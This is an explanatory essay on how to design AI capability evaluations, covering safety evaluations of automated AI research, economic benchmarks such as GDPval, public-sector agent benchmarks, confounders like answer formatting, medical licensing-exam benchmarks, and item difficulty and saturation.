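Finally, the result should motivate a useful response. Ngo sees safety evaluations as a way to set clear points at which people will act. If nobody knows what the action would be, he thinks working that out is often more valuable than building the test. He expects product releases, demonstrations and alarming incidents to drive action much better than evaluations do by default. He also advises evaluators to aim for either insight or persuasion, since a test that tries to do both will probably do neither well.

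Irregular's procedure covers the last two criteria fairly well, because it starts from a threat and a decision. It does less to guarantee rigour. Each step involves assumptions, such as that the official is concerned only with insiders, and a critic could suspect the evaluators of choosing assumptions that made the model look safe. The evaluators can address this suspicion by publishing their assumptions before they run the test.

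### Automated AI research as a test case

Ngo's example of a weak target for evaluation was automated machine-learning research, in which AI systems work to improve AI. In 2024 he argued that this capability worried only people who already believed AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and that even they didn't think such a catastrophe required it.

By 2026 the capability had become much more prominent. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a section on automated research and development that used AI research as an early proxy for the same danger in other fields. Commercial interest now also gives people who don't fear catastrophe a reason to want the capability measured. In *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) include "recursive self-improvement", or AI that improves AI, among the eleven domains they consider most valuable.

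Anthropic also used its assessment to decide whether a model needed the next level of safeguards, though it acknowledged that it had left that level largely undefined. These evaluations therefore do much better on Ngo's third criterion than they did in 2024, and somewhat better on his fourth.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking several skills that AI research requires, including software engineering, running experiments, replicating published research, and generating and selecting ideas, but current evaluations mostly cover tasks related to software engineering. The paper treats scores on these evaluations as one metric among several. The scores give information about how far AI could automate research, but not about how well people are overseeing it.

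Many of the tests have also become too easy. According to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, most of Anthropic's evaluations of autonomous work had saturated, so the company based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so estimates of 1% and 45% would have produced the same answer. Five people initially chose a higher probability, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify their answers, which METR thought could bias the result towards low risk.

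METR also had two objections to the choice of target, which a better survey would not have resolved. The report tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but AI progress could speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans still chose the direction. Using AI research as an early warning for other fields also requires an argument that automation will become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought this was likely but found no explicit argument for it.

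METR still agreed that the risk from this model was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Such a record of public use is good evidence, but it isn't available when a model is first released.

To partly address saturation, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends reporting time horizons where the data allow it. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. The scale has no fixed top, so it meets Ngo's second criterion as long as evaluators can produce longer tasks, though a time horizon for programming still leaves out the choice of research ideas. Evaluators can also build harder tests. When Kan and colleagues' benchmark came out in November 2026, the best model scored only 12% overall.

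### Starting from intelligence or from work

Researchers who build general benchmarks usually start from abilities they regard as central to intelligence, such as reasoning, mathematics or understanding language. Wei's advice on popular benchmarks reflects this, since he warns against testing things that researchers don't care about. This approach is sensible for people trying to improve models in general, because progress on a basic ability may help with many tasks nobody has thought of yet. Its weakness is that someone else has to work out what the score means for any particular job.

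Buyers and public bodies know which work they need done, but a job like accounting is too broad to test as a whole, so they have to choose tasks to represent it.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) did this for a large part of the American economy, to assess the economic relevance of AI models before businesses had adopted them widely. The researchers at OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product and selected the mostly digital occupations that paid the most in total wages, up to five per sector. They had a language model classify every task listed for an occupation in a government database, and counted the occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

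People with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. In one task, the model has to write a manual telling the concierges at a private golf club in Hawaii how to book the club's guest accommodation. On average, a task would take an expert seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared deliverables from models and humans, without being told which was which, and chose the better one. The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work that graders considered as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. A later conference poster for *GDPval* gives about 74% for the top model. But the graders could sometimes guess where the work came from, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred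 to itself by name.

These results support a claim about well-specified, self-contained computer work, which is narrower than a claim about 44 occupations. The golf club task came with a document listing the booking steps and another with screenshots, whereas a real concierge might first have to find out how the booking system worked and which colleague to ask. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on communicating with other people, on a company's own software or on extensive unwritten knowledge. They also found that models did worse when the prompt contained less context.

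OpenAI has since compared the scores with how businesses use its models. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by two of its researchers, reports that use of its most advanced models grew faster in departments doing the kinds of work where benchmark scores had risen more. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments. This is weak support, because a correlation of that size accounts for only about 12% of the variation. With so few departments, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship. Usage is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since people may try a model because they have heard that it improved.

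Kan and colleagues reject choosing tasks by share of GDP because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that profit most from advanced models. Their benchmark deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. Asking who needs the result resolves much of this disagreement. A labour economist needs to know about insurance clerks because there are a lot of them, whereas someone tracking the most advanced models can reasonably concentrate on chip design. Neither benchmark would help much in measuring how well models handle a household's errands, which OpenAI covers in a separate benchmark, *LifeVal*.

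### What a public body would need

A government office has to do its work competently, follow the law, treat people fairly and account for its spending. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) investigated whether any existing benchmark could help such an office decide whether to use an AI agent. Four of the five authors had also worked on Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks.

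Four criteria for a suitable benchmark come from research on public administration and automation. The benchmark should test a process made up of connected tasks, use realistic tasks and data, cover work that public bodies do or that has to meet the same requirements, and report both cost and fairness. The first criterion is partly a response to the failures of automated benefits systems in the Netherlands and Michigan, which studies often attribute to too much attention to the moment of decision and too little to the steps before and after it. A model that correctly decides 95% of complete benefit applications could still do serious harm if it loses documents or sends the wrong letter.

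Rystrøm and colleagues searched for papers on benchmarks for AI agents and found about 1,300. They had a language model label each paper against the criteria. To develop and check the model's instructions, they labelled 54 papers by hand, with two people reading each paper, and revised the definitions over three rounds.

No benchmark met all the criteria. Of the papers, 77.6% reported neither cost nor fairness, 20.7% reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one reported both. Just eight benchmarks tested a whole process specific to the public sector, in areas such as court administration, logistics and climate finance.

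The main result is fairly safe because it depends heavily on the labels for cost and fairness, where the language model agreed well with the human readers. The count of eight is less certain. The model agreed poorly with the humans on what counted as a process (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and it applied that label about three times as often. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the humans were generally stricter, so the model's mistakes would not hide a complete benchmark. That is true for processes and realism, but the model was stricter about relevance to the public sector. It labelled 15.2% of the sample as relevant, compared with the humans' 23.5%, so it could have missed a few complete benchmarks.

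Missing some criteria also matters less than missing others. An office can find out what an agent costs by running it on a few dozen cases. Fairness is harder to add afterwards, because the test cases have to include enough people from each group, and realistic processes are harder still. The paper recommends using the criteria to judge how much a benchmark can contribute, and treating anything the benchmark leaves out as a limit on what its score supports.

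### The pull towards what a machine can score

Even evaluators who start from the right decision can drift unintentionally towards targets that are easy to grade. For example, a team might list ten skills, find that a program can check three of them, and publish a benchmark of those three under a name that covers all ten.

Existing evaluations of AI research mostly cover software engineering, perhaps because a program can run a piece of code and see whether it passes its tests, but can't easily tell whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Rystrøm and colleagues suspect that technical convenience, the conventions of computer science and the availability of data also explain the shortage of benchmarks for government. Convenient material can also include tasks unrelated to the capability being measured. Gekker and colleagues point out that several cybersecurity evaluations reused a student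 hacking competition because it was large and varied, although some of its puzzles, such as finding a way through a maze, have little to do with security.

Avoiding this bias takes a lot of expert time. In *GDPval*, each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, and each took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about a year of full-time work. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also trained an automated grader. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. These rates are close, but the automated grader could still have a consistent preference that the average doesn't show. The researchers note that models often favour their own answers, and they still recommend human graders.

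Other evaluators have used automation at a larger scale. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, rates models against one another instead of against a human expert. Its top three models recently scored 1866, 1857 and 1856. On the usual scale for such ratings, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so a buyer might as well choose among these three on price. But the ratings don't measure whether any of them is good enough to do the job, which was the purpose of the original comparison with experts.

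The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends deciding whether to automate as a separate design step, and checking automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample. It also suggests using automated tests for screening, with humans reviewing results periodically. As a simple precaution, evaluators can write down what they would measure if grading took no time or money, then note what the automated version leaves out. Ngo's preference for simple evaluations is a reason not to make human grading too elaborate, since a panel of experts with a long marking scheme gives evaluators more room to get the answer they want.

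### When to build no evaluation

Building an evaluation takes experts' time, so the result should have some chance of changing what people do. If a company will apply the same safeguards whether a model scores 40% or 90%, the score won't affect its choice of safeguards. For example, another quick biology quiz would have been of little use to Anthropic in 2026, because its models already passed most such tests and it had already applied the safeguards.

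It can also be too early to build an evaluation. If nobody knows what they would do about a high score, Ngo advises working out the response first, which he thinks is often neglected. This is good advice about priorities but too strict as a general rule. Planning a response can take years, and people may take it more seriously once they have seen a model demonstrate the capability. Ngo also accepts insight as a sufficient reason for an evaluation. A team that builds one for this reason should be clear that it is doing research, and shouldn't present the result as grounds for releasing or withholding a model.

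Sometimes a different kind of evidence is better than a test. For automated AI research, METR suggests that Anthropic also track how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on different research inputs. If AI were speeding up the company's research, these figures might show it even after every test had saturated. A small office choosing a model to help with its correspondence may learn more by giving two models last month's letters than by commissioning a benchmark, provided it removes personal information and someone reads the replies.

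## Making the target specific

Once evaluators have decided which capability to measure, they usually have a phrase such as "coding ability" or "clinical reasoning", which is too vague to score. They first have to say precisely what they mean by it. Then they have to build a test whose score depends on that capability and on little else. Specificity covers both, and an evaluation can have one without the other. One team might define logical deduction very carefully and then demand answers in a file format that half the models get wrong. Another might build a clean test of something it never defined. (In medical testing, "specificity" means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears, which is a different idea.)

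### From a phrase to a definition

Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level scheme from the social sciences. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematized concept is the explicit definition the evaluators choose, including the observable signs they will count. The measurement instruments are the tasks, marking schemes and scoring programs, and the measurements are the scores. They want evaluators to settle the definition separately from the instruments so that people who don't build tests can join the discussion. A programmer who thinks "coding ability" should include reviewing other people's code can easily object to a written definition that leaves this out, but might never notice the omission in a folder of test scripts.

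The table takes "coding ability" through three levels of detail.

| Statement of the target | What a high score supports |
|---|---|
| Coding ability | Very little until someone says which kind of coding, since two teams could build tests with nothing in common |
| Fixing reported faults in existing Python projects | A claim about maintaining Python software, if the items are a fair sample of such faults |
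| Given the code and a user's report from one of twelve named projects, writing a change that passes the project's tests, with a terminal, no internet access and one attempt | A claim about faults like these in those projects, under those conditions |

Defining the target in more detail makes a claim about it easier to support but less interesting. Hardly anyone cares how a model performs on twelve particular Python projects, for example, so evaluators who define the target that narrowly still need evidence that the result extends to other Python software. But without the detailed definition, nobody could repeat the test or tell what it left out. Good evaluators therefore state both targets and explain why results on the detailed one are evidence about the broader one.

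The decision an evaluation informs determines how finely to divide its target. Finding security flaws, for example, could count as one capability or as several, one for each type of flaw. Gekker and colleagues recommend the division that is efficient to test and fits the decision. A regulator worried about attacks on banks may need only one figure, while a company deciding which of its products to protect first needs a figure for each type.

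### Working backwards from the claim

Educational testers have a method, called evidence-centered design, for getting from a definition to a set of questions. Mislevy and colleagues described it in 2003. It treats an exam as a way of collecting evidence about a student. The designer starts with the claim they want to make, then decides what behaviour would be evidence for it, and only then chooses items that would draw out that behaviour. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to language models.

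Suppose a software company wants to know whether a model can make the first attempt at fixing reported faults. Before designing anything, it states the intended use: which models it will test, who will read the results and what they will do with them. Here, engineering managers will decide whether to let the model submit changes for human review. The company then works through five modules:

1. **Capability.** The claim is that the model can repair ordinary faults in the company's Python services without breaking anything else. The company explains why this matters for the managers' decision.
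2. **Content.** Convincing evidence would be a change that removes the cause of the fault. Suitable items are past reports that describe only the symptoms, because a report that names the faulty line would not show whether the model can find the cause.
3. **Adaptation.** Every model gets the same instructions and tools, unless there is a good reason to vary them. The company checks that the wording doesn't put some models at a disadvantage.
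4. **Assembly.** If 3,000 old reports are available and there is time to run 200, the company decides how to pick them and whether 200 is enough.
5. **Evidence.** The company first decides what to extract from each response, such as whether the fault is gone and whether the older tests still pass. Then it decides how to combine the results, for example into one average or a separate figure for each kind of fault.

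In each module, the designers describe their choice, justify it and support it with evidence. For the content module, they might describe the choice as "200 closed reports" and justify it by saying that each one requires the reader to find an unknown cause. To support this, they could have three engineers read the reports and remove any that give the cause away. Liu and colleagues turn this process into a worksheet of 20 questions.

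They tried the worksheet on three older benchmarks, with two or three authors examining each benchmark's paper, and found that the papers described their choices but offered little justification or support for them. SuperGLUE aimed to measure general language understanding and included tasks such as causal reasoning, but its paper did not define these abilities or explain how they contribute to understanding. HELM reused a set of yes/no questions called BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things, without showing that the questions could reveal bias. It also capped each dataset at 1,000 items without describing how the items were chosen. Developers often justified a metric only by calling it standard.

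Three benchmarks are too few to represent the field, and Liu and colleagues relied only on the papers, so they may have missed explanations published elsewhere. They have not shown that developers who use the worksheet build better benchmarks, and they suggest studying its usefulness. They also acknowledge that collecting the evidence could be expensive. A small team could reasonably answer all 20 questions briefly and spend its money on testing the two or three assumptions that would matter most if they were wrong.

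### What else affects the score

Even when the target is well defined, a model usually needs other skills to get an item right. If models differ in these skills, the skills are confounders, which can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the target.

The answer format is the easiest confounder to see. Many benchmarks require answers in JSON, which uses braces and quotation marks to make data readable by programs, and one misplaced bracket can make a correct answer unreadable. In an extreme case from *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), four models solved between 77% and 85% of GSM8K problems when given no instructions about format. None of their answers was valid JSON, so a scoring program that accepted only JSON would have given all four models zero.

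Instruction-following is a broader version of the same problem. If a prompt contains nine rules about how to present a solution, the score partly measures how well the model keeps track of them. Bean and colleagues point out that complex instructions can lower weaker models' scores disproportionately, so a long prompt may exaggerate the gap between strong and weak models. Prompt wording can affect the score even when the rules stay the same, because a model may understand one phrasing better than another.

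Background knowledge is harder to separate from the target. A puzzle about inheritance law requires both deduction and some idea of what an executor does, so a wrong answer doesn't show which was missing. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) studied how common such mixtures are. They wrote scales for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, several branches of knowledge and the ability to identify relevant information, and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of items, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

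Many of the benchmarks measured several things at once. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable use of almost every other ability. Some tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that their scores would barely reflect differences in that ability. Zhou and colleagues call this a lack of sensitivity. *Microsoft's ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one.

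Requiring many correct answers within one item can also distort a score. If an item contains ten additions and all must be correct, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of such items (0.95 to the tenth power). The item looks much harder than a single addition, although the arithmetic is no more advanced.

### How a formatting error can change the winner

Suppose model A solves 80% of a set of problems and model B solves 75%. Model A puts 90% of its answers in the required format, while model B formats all of them correctly. The scoring program gives credit only for answers that are both right and readable. If model A's formatting errors are unrelated to whether it solved the problem, the scores are:

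- model A: 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72
- model B: 0.75 × 1.00 = 0.75

Model B wins by three points although model A is the better problem solver. The result also depends on which answers model A formats incorrectly. If they are all correct answers, it scores 70%, and if they are all wrong anyway, it scores 80% and wins. Dividing 72% by 90% gives the true share of problems model A solves only if its formatting errors and its problem-solving errors are independent. They may well not be, since a model has more chances to make both in a long and difficult solution.

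Whether 72 for model A and 75 for model B is the wrong result depends on the claim being tested. It is wrong if the claim is that model A is worse at mathematics. But a company whose software will crash on unreadable answers has good reason to prefer model B, at least until somebody fixes model A's formatting.

### How far format and wording move real scores

Besides the risk of unreadable answers, having to use a format may make a model reason less well. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured this effect in ten models on three reasoning tests, which covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Each model answered the same questions freely and in four formats, including JSON. To avoid counting formatting errors such as broken brackets as bad reasoning, the researchers searched the text in other ways when the program couldn't read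 a formatted answer, and they had a language model judge the mathematics answers.

The table shows each model's average percentage score across the three tests and how many points it gained or lost when the prompt asked for a format.

| Model | Free answer | Change with a requested format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 |
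| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 |

These changes are large enough to reorder models with similar scores. OLMo 3.1 32B beats GPT-5.4 nano by 1.9 points when both answer freely and loses by 1.5 when both have to use a format. All six models with publicly available weights got worse on average, while three of the four commercial models improved slightly. Letting a model answer freely and then asking it to reformat the answer recovered most of the loss.

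Software can also enforce a format by blocking any token that would break its rules. Lee and colleagues found that asking for a format lowered the open models' scores by an average of 3.9 points in the main comparison, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for three models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, but enforcing it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 25.3 points.

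The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 conflict even more sharply. Lee and colleagues found that asking for JSON raised its score on competition mathematics by about one point. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that JSON reduced its score on 100 hard mathematics problems from 88.7% to 52.5%. Fan's JSON instructions were much more demanding, with separate fields for the known values, the approach and a check on every step. Much of the loss also occurred because the model reached its output limit before finishing, so a higher limit might have reduced the loss considerably.

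Fan also tested a third version of the prompt, requesting the same detailed analysis in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of wording from the effect of format. Haiku scored 80.7% with this version, so the more detailed request accounts for about 8 points of the loss and the JSON for about 28. On easy GSM8K problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model, the difficulty of the problems, the complexity of the format and the output limit. An evaluator therefore can't take a standard correction from one of these papers and has to measure the effect on the models and items being tested.

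### Removing or measuring the confounders

The easiest remedy is for the scoring program to record separately whether each answer was right and whether it was readable. The program must reliably find the answer in a badly formatted response, so someone should check a sample by hand. Lee and colleagues found that their original program for scoring mathematics missed correct answers more often in some formats, which made formatting appear to hurt performance more than it did.

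A baseline test measures the side skill alone. To test formatting, evaluators can ask for something trivial, such as the number 7 in the correct field. To test background knowledge, they can ask what an executor is before setting the inheritance puzzle, so that they don't mistake ignorance of the term for a failure of deduction. But a model that formats trivial answers perfectly may still struggle with the format while solving a hard problem, as Fan's results suggest. A baseline is therefore best for finding models that lack the side skill altogether.

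Retries deal with isolated formatting errors. If the program can't read an answer, it prompts the model to resend the same answer in the right format. The prompt must not reveal whether the answer was correct, and the evaluators should check that the model hasn't changed its answer. Otherwise, a model that formats badly gets a second attempt at the problem.

Paired items differ in one respect that should change the answer. *The Ideal Benchmark*, an undated guide, gives the example of asking where the lamp is in a picture of a lamp on a table. A model could answer correctly without understanding "on", because lamps are usually on tables. A second picture, with the lamp under the table, makes that shortcut fail. The two items must not differ in any other way that helps the model answer. The guide criticises a pair in which the model has to choose the picture of a red ball in a black bin, but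 the other picture contains no red ball. The model only has to spot the ball, so the pair doesn't test spatial understanding. The other picture should have shown a red ball next to the bin.

Evaluators can also use pairs of test items to investigate a confounder, much as *GSM-Symbolic* did with GSM8K. They could give a model the same fault reports in plain English and in insurance jargon, and see how many more faults it fixes in the plain version. For prompt wording, they can write several equivalent prompts and report the range of scores. If two models are four points apart and rewording the prompt moves each model's score by six, the evaluators don't yet know which model is better.

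Evaluators shouldn't remove every skill other than the one they want to measure. A programmer's job includes following instructions, so a coding test that required no instruction-following would isolate coding ability better but be less like the work.

### When the target is too narrow

Evaluators can also control a test so tightly that it leaves out most of the capability they want to measure. A test of single-line corrections to short Python functions would be easy to specify and score, with few confounders, but it would be poor evidence of how well a model can develop software.

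To avoid this, evaluators can define the task space, which is the set of tasks the claim covers, and then sample from it. For fault repair, they might list the kinds of fault, project sizes and subject areas of the software, then draw items at random from each group, which survey researchers call stratified sampling. In Bean and colleagues' review, 27% of the benchmarks instead relied at least in part on whatever data was readily available.

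A test score can depend as much on the mix of items as on the model. Suppose a model repairs 90% of display faults and 40% of security faults, and users report equal numbers of each. It would score 65% on a representative test. If nine tenths of the items were display faults because those reports were easier to collect, it would score 85%.

A random sample will consist mostly of common cases, which a model can often get right by following familiar patterns. *The Ideal Benchmark* therefore recommends including plenty of unlikely cases. Evaluators can do this and keep the overall figure representative by oversampling rare cases, reporting them separately, and weighting them by their actual frequency in the overall figure. With security faults, for instance, a manager can use the overall figure to estimate how much work the model will save, and the separate figure to judge whether it is safe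 to use the model on the login page.

### Looking for what a benchmark leaves out

A list of tasks can only include what its authors thought of. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, a study first released in December 2025, look for omissions automatically. They use a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Another program gives each feature a label, such as "English Premier League football discussions", and the researchers treat it as a concept. They run a benchmark's text through the model and record how active each concept is. Its coverage is

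coverage of a concept = its total activity on the benchmark / the average total activity of all concepts.

A coverage of 1 is average for that benchmark, and a value very close to 0 means the concept is missing.

In the main experiment, they applied the method to ten well-known benchmarks with the model Llama 3.1 8B. They found 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, that were missing from all ten. These included regulatory compliance and an assistant explaining why it needs more information. Individual benchmarks also lacked concepts that seem relevant to their purpose. For example, AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, lacked one labelled "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". They also analysed SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark in which models write changes to Python projects and unit tests check them. Compilation and computer security were among its least represented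 concepts, and none of its twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool. Results on SWE-Bench are therefore weak evidence about either kind of work, though they may still be good evidence about ordinary Python maintenance.

The count of 314 is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody designed the ten benchmarks as a complete set and most concepts are irrelevant to any particular one. Another language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of the concepts relevant, depending on the benchmark. The coverage formula also uses the benchmark's input text, whereas an assistant is more likely to explain its limitations in a reply. Coverage of such concepts may therefore be low because the researchers looked at inputs instead of replies.

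The results were stable when Bohacek and colleagues repeatedly removed a fifth of the items. But the method can find only concepts that the model represents, so it will miss a subject that both the model and the benchmark lack. The automatic labels can also be vague. The output is most useful as a list of suggestions for someone who knows the subject. An experienced programmer, for example, can see that a coding benchmark needs to cover security faults but not Premier League football.

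### Medical benchmarks built from licensing exams

Medical benchmarks show that a test with a clear format and a respectable origin can still miss its target. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. Of these, 60% used public benchmarks based on medical exams, most often MedQA, which consists of short descriptions of patients with multiple-choice questions. Researchers have cited such results as evidence that models have clinical knowledge or reason like doctors.

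A medical exam question leaves out much of a doctor's work. It supplies a written summary of the patient and a list of possible answers, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and work out which of the patient's remarks matter. Exam developers have spent decades refining these tests by observing how people perform, and for people the exam is a reasonable proxy for readiness to practise. Someone who knows the drug interactions has probably also spent years learning to examine patients. A language model can know the interactions without having learned any of a doctor's other skills, so Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the proxy works for models.

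*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84–90% on tests in the style of the US licensing exam and 45–69% on tests that simulate practice. These ranges come from different benchmarks with different scoring rules, so the gap partly reflects how hard each benchmark is. The review cites better evidence from another study, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% when models read a standard case description to 62.7% when they had to talk with the patient. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may show a smaller drop.

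*Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (2026) adds that doctors make a series of connected decisions, from tests to treatment to follow-up, while most evaluations score each question separately. If a case needs five correct decisions and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will handle only 59% of cases without a mistake.

The exams still have sensible defenders. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (2025) describes them as a consistent, high-stakes way to check whether a model has the breadth and depth of knowledge expected of a licensed doctor. Gong and colleagues consider exam scores a misleading measure of clinical readiness, but they acknowledge that benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and that doctors immediately understand what passing a licensing exam means. *A roadmap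 for medical large language models* (2026) accepts that exam-style questions are useful for measuring knowledge recall. Defenders can also point out that medicine uses the exam to check for essential knowledge and doesn't treat a pass as proof of everything else a doctor needs. Used in the same way, the exam could rule out models that lack this knowledge, and other tests could establish whether the remaining models can work with patients.

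This is a good defence of the exam, but not of the claim that a model which passes it reasons like a doctor. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals match exam questions to the records of real patients with similar conditions, then check whether the models that do better on the questions also diagnose the patients more accurately. If they do, the exam is a useful predictor of diagnostic accuracy, even if it hardly resembles a consultation. In small-scale experiments with clinical data, they found significant gaps in the validity of popular medical benchmarks.

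## Setting the difficulty, the number of items and the scoring

An item can't help evaluators compare two models if both always pass it or both always fail it. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, and every model under comparison passes the same 120 and fails the same 50. Only the remaining 30 items affect the ranking, and all the scores fall between 60% and 75%.

Such items can still support other claims. If every model fails to translate a rare language, that is worth knowing, although it doesn't show which model is closest to succeeding.

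### Matching the items to the models

One remedy is to try the items on several models and drop the items that are uninformative. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes how the developers of MMLU-Pro tested eight models on the MMLU questions, removed 5,886 that most of the eight got right, and added harder questions from other sources. The resulting benchmark suits models at least as strong as those eight, but someone comparing much weaker models might want to keep the easy questions.

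Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each benchmark item 20 times on six Qwen3 models of different sizes and recorded how its pass rate changed from the weakest model to the strongest. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, pass rates showed no overall improvement for about 62% of the items. They also flagged items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would easily explain. Some of the flagged items they inspected had faulty content or scoring.

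But a flag is only a reason to check an item, because the method can flag up to 5% of sound items by chance and its results depend on the models used. Hu and colleagues flagged about 4% of GSM8K items with one set of models and 28% with another. GPQA had the highest rate with all three sets of models, between 48% and 58%, so its items deserve a closer look regardless of which set is chosen.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, puts difficulty and ability on one scale. In its simplest version,

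probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model has a 50% chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The information an item gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing, so it peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. An item that a model passes 98% of the time gives about a thirteenth as much information as one it passes half the time.

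Evaluators who need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold should put most of their items near that threshold, including some just below it. Developers who want to follow progress for several years need a much wider spread of difficulty, though many items will then be uninformative about any one model. Gekker and colleagues usually prefer a range of difficulties for safety evaluations, but consider a suite of similarly difficult items useful in some cases.

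Adaptive testing avoids part of this compromise by choosing each question according to how well the model has done so far. It needs a difficulty estimate for every question, which normally requires collecting answers from many models. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) reduces the need for these answers by training a model to predict difficulty from a question's content. Gekker and colleagues warn that a suite whose contents keep changing may become inconsistent or unreliable.

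The simple formula also treats ability as one quantity. BenchMIRT, a method from the American research institute Ai2, estimates several capabilities at once, along with how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Its data cover 100 models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions, which is far more than most teams could collect for a new evaluation.

Evaluators can also change an item's difficulty without changing its subject, for instance by adding a time limit or misleading details. Gekker and colleagues suggest naming variables in a program after unrelated encryption standards. This can make the item much harder for a language model. The score then partly measures how well the model ignores distractions, which is fine if real programs are just as confusing.

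### Human solving time

Before any model has taken a test, evaluators often estimate its difficulty from how long people need. Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, uses the time the first human team took to solve each exercise. According to Gekker and colleagues, this was a good guide to difficulty for that set.

The time a team takes to solve an exercise can be a misleading measure of its difficulty. Some cryptography exercises require a program to try an enormous number of combinations. A team may see the solution in minutes and then wait hours for the program to finish, which makes the exercise look harder than it is. Recording people's working time separately from the computer's running time would fix this problem. Solving time also depends on who took part, and the fastest team in a competition is hardly typical.

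Different questions may be hard for people and for models. NIST estimated the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a selection of hard science questions, for 22 leading models. The question writers had labelled some as undergraduate level and others as graduate or expert level, but the typical difficulty for the models was about the same in each group. NIST points out that the labels may not reflect how hard the questions are for people either.

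Human time is therefore a reasonable first estimate of difficulty, which evaluators should revise once they have results from models. It is more directly relevant when the claim is about how much human work a model could take over, as with time horizons.

### When a benchmark saturates

When the leading models all score near the maximum, a small share of faulty items can matter more than real differences between the models. On a 1,000-item test, models that score 97% and 98% differ by ten correct answers. If 5% of the items are faulty, as Vendrow and colleagues estimated for GSM8K, then 50 items are faulty, five times the difference between the models.

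Gekker and colleagues recommend that a team estimate, before building a suite, how long it will stay useful. The team could plot recent models' scores on a pilot version and estimate when the best model will score above 90%. If that is likely within six months, a test that is quick to write may be a better choice than one that takes a year.

Replacing the easiest items keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it also lowers every model's score. To compare models tested before and after the change, evaluators have to keep some items in both versions. The old version can still serve as a quick check that a new model hasn't lost a skill its predecessor had.

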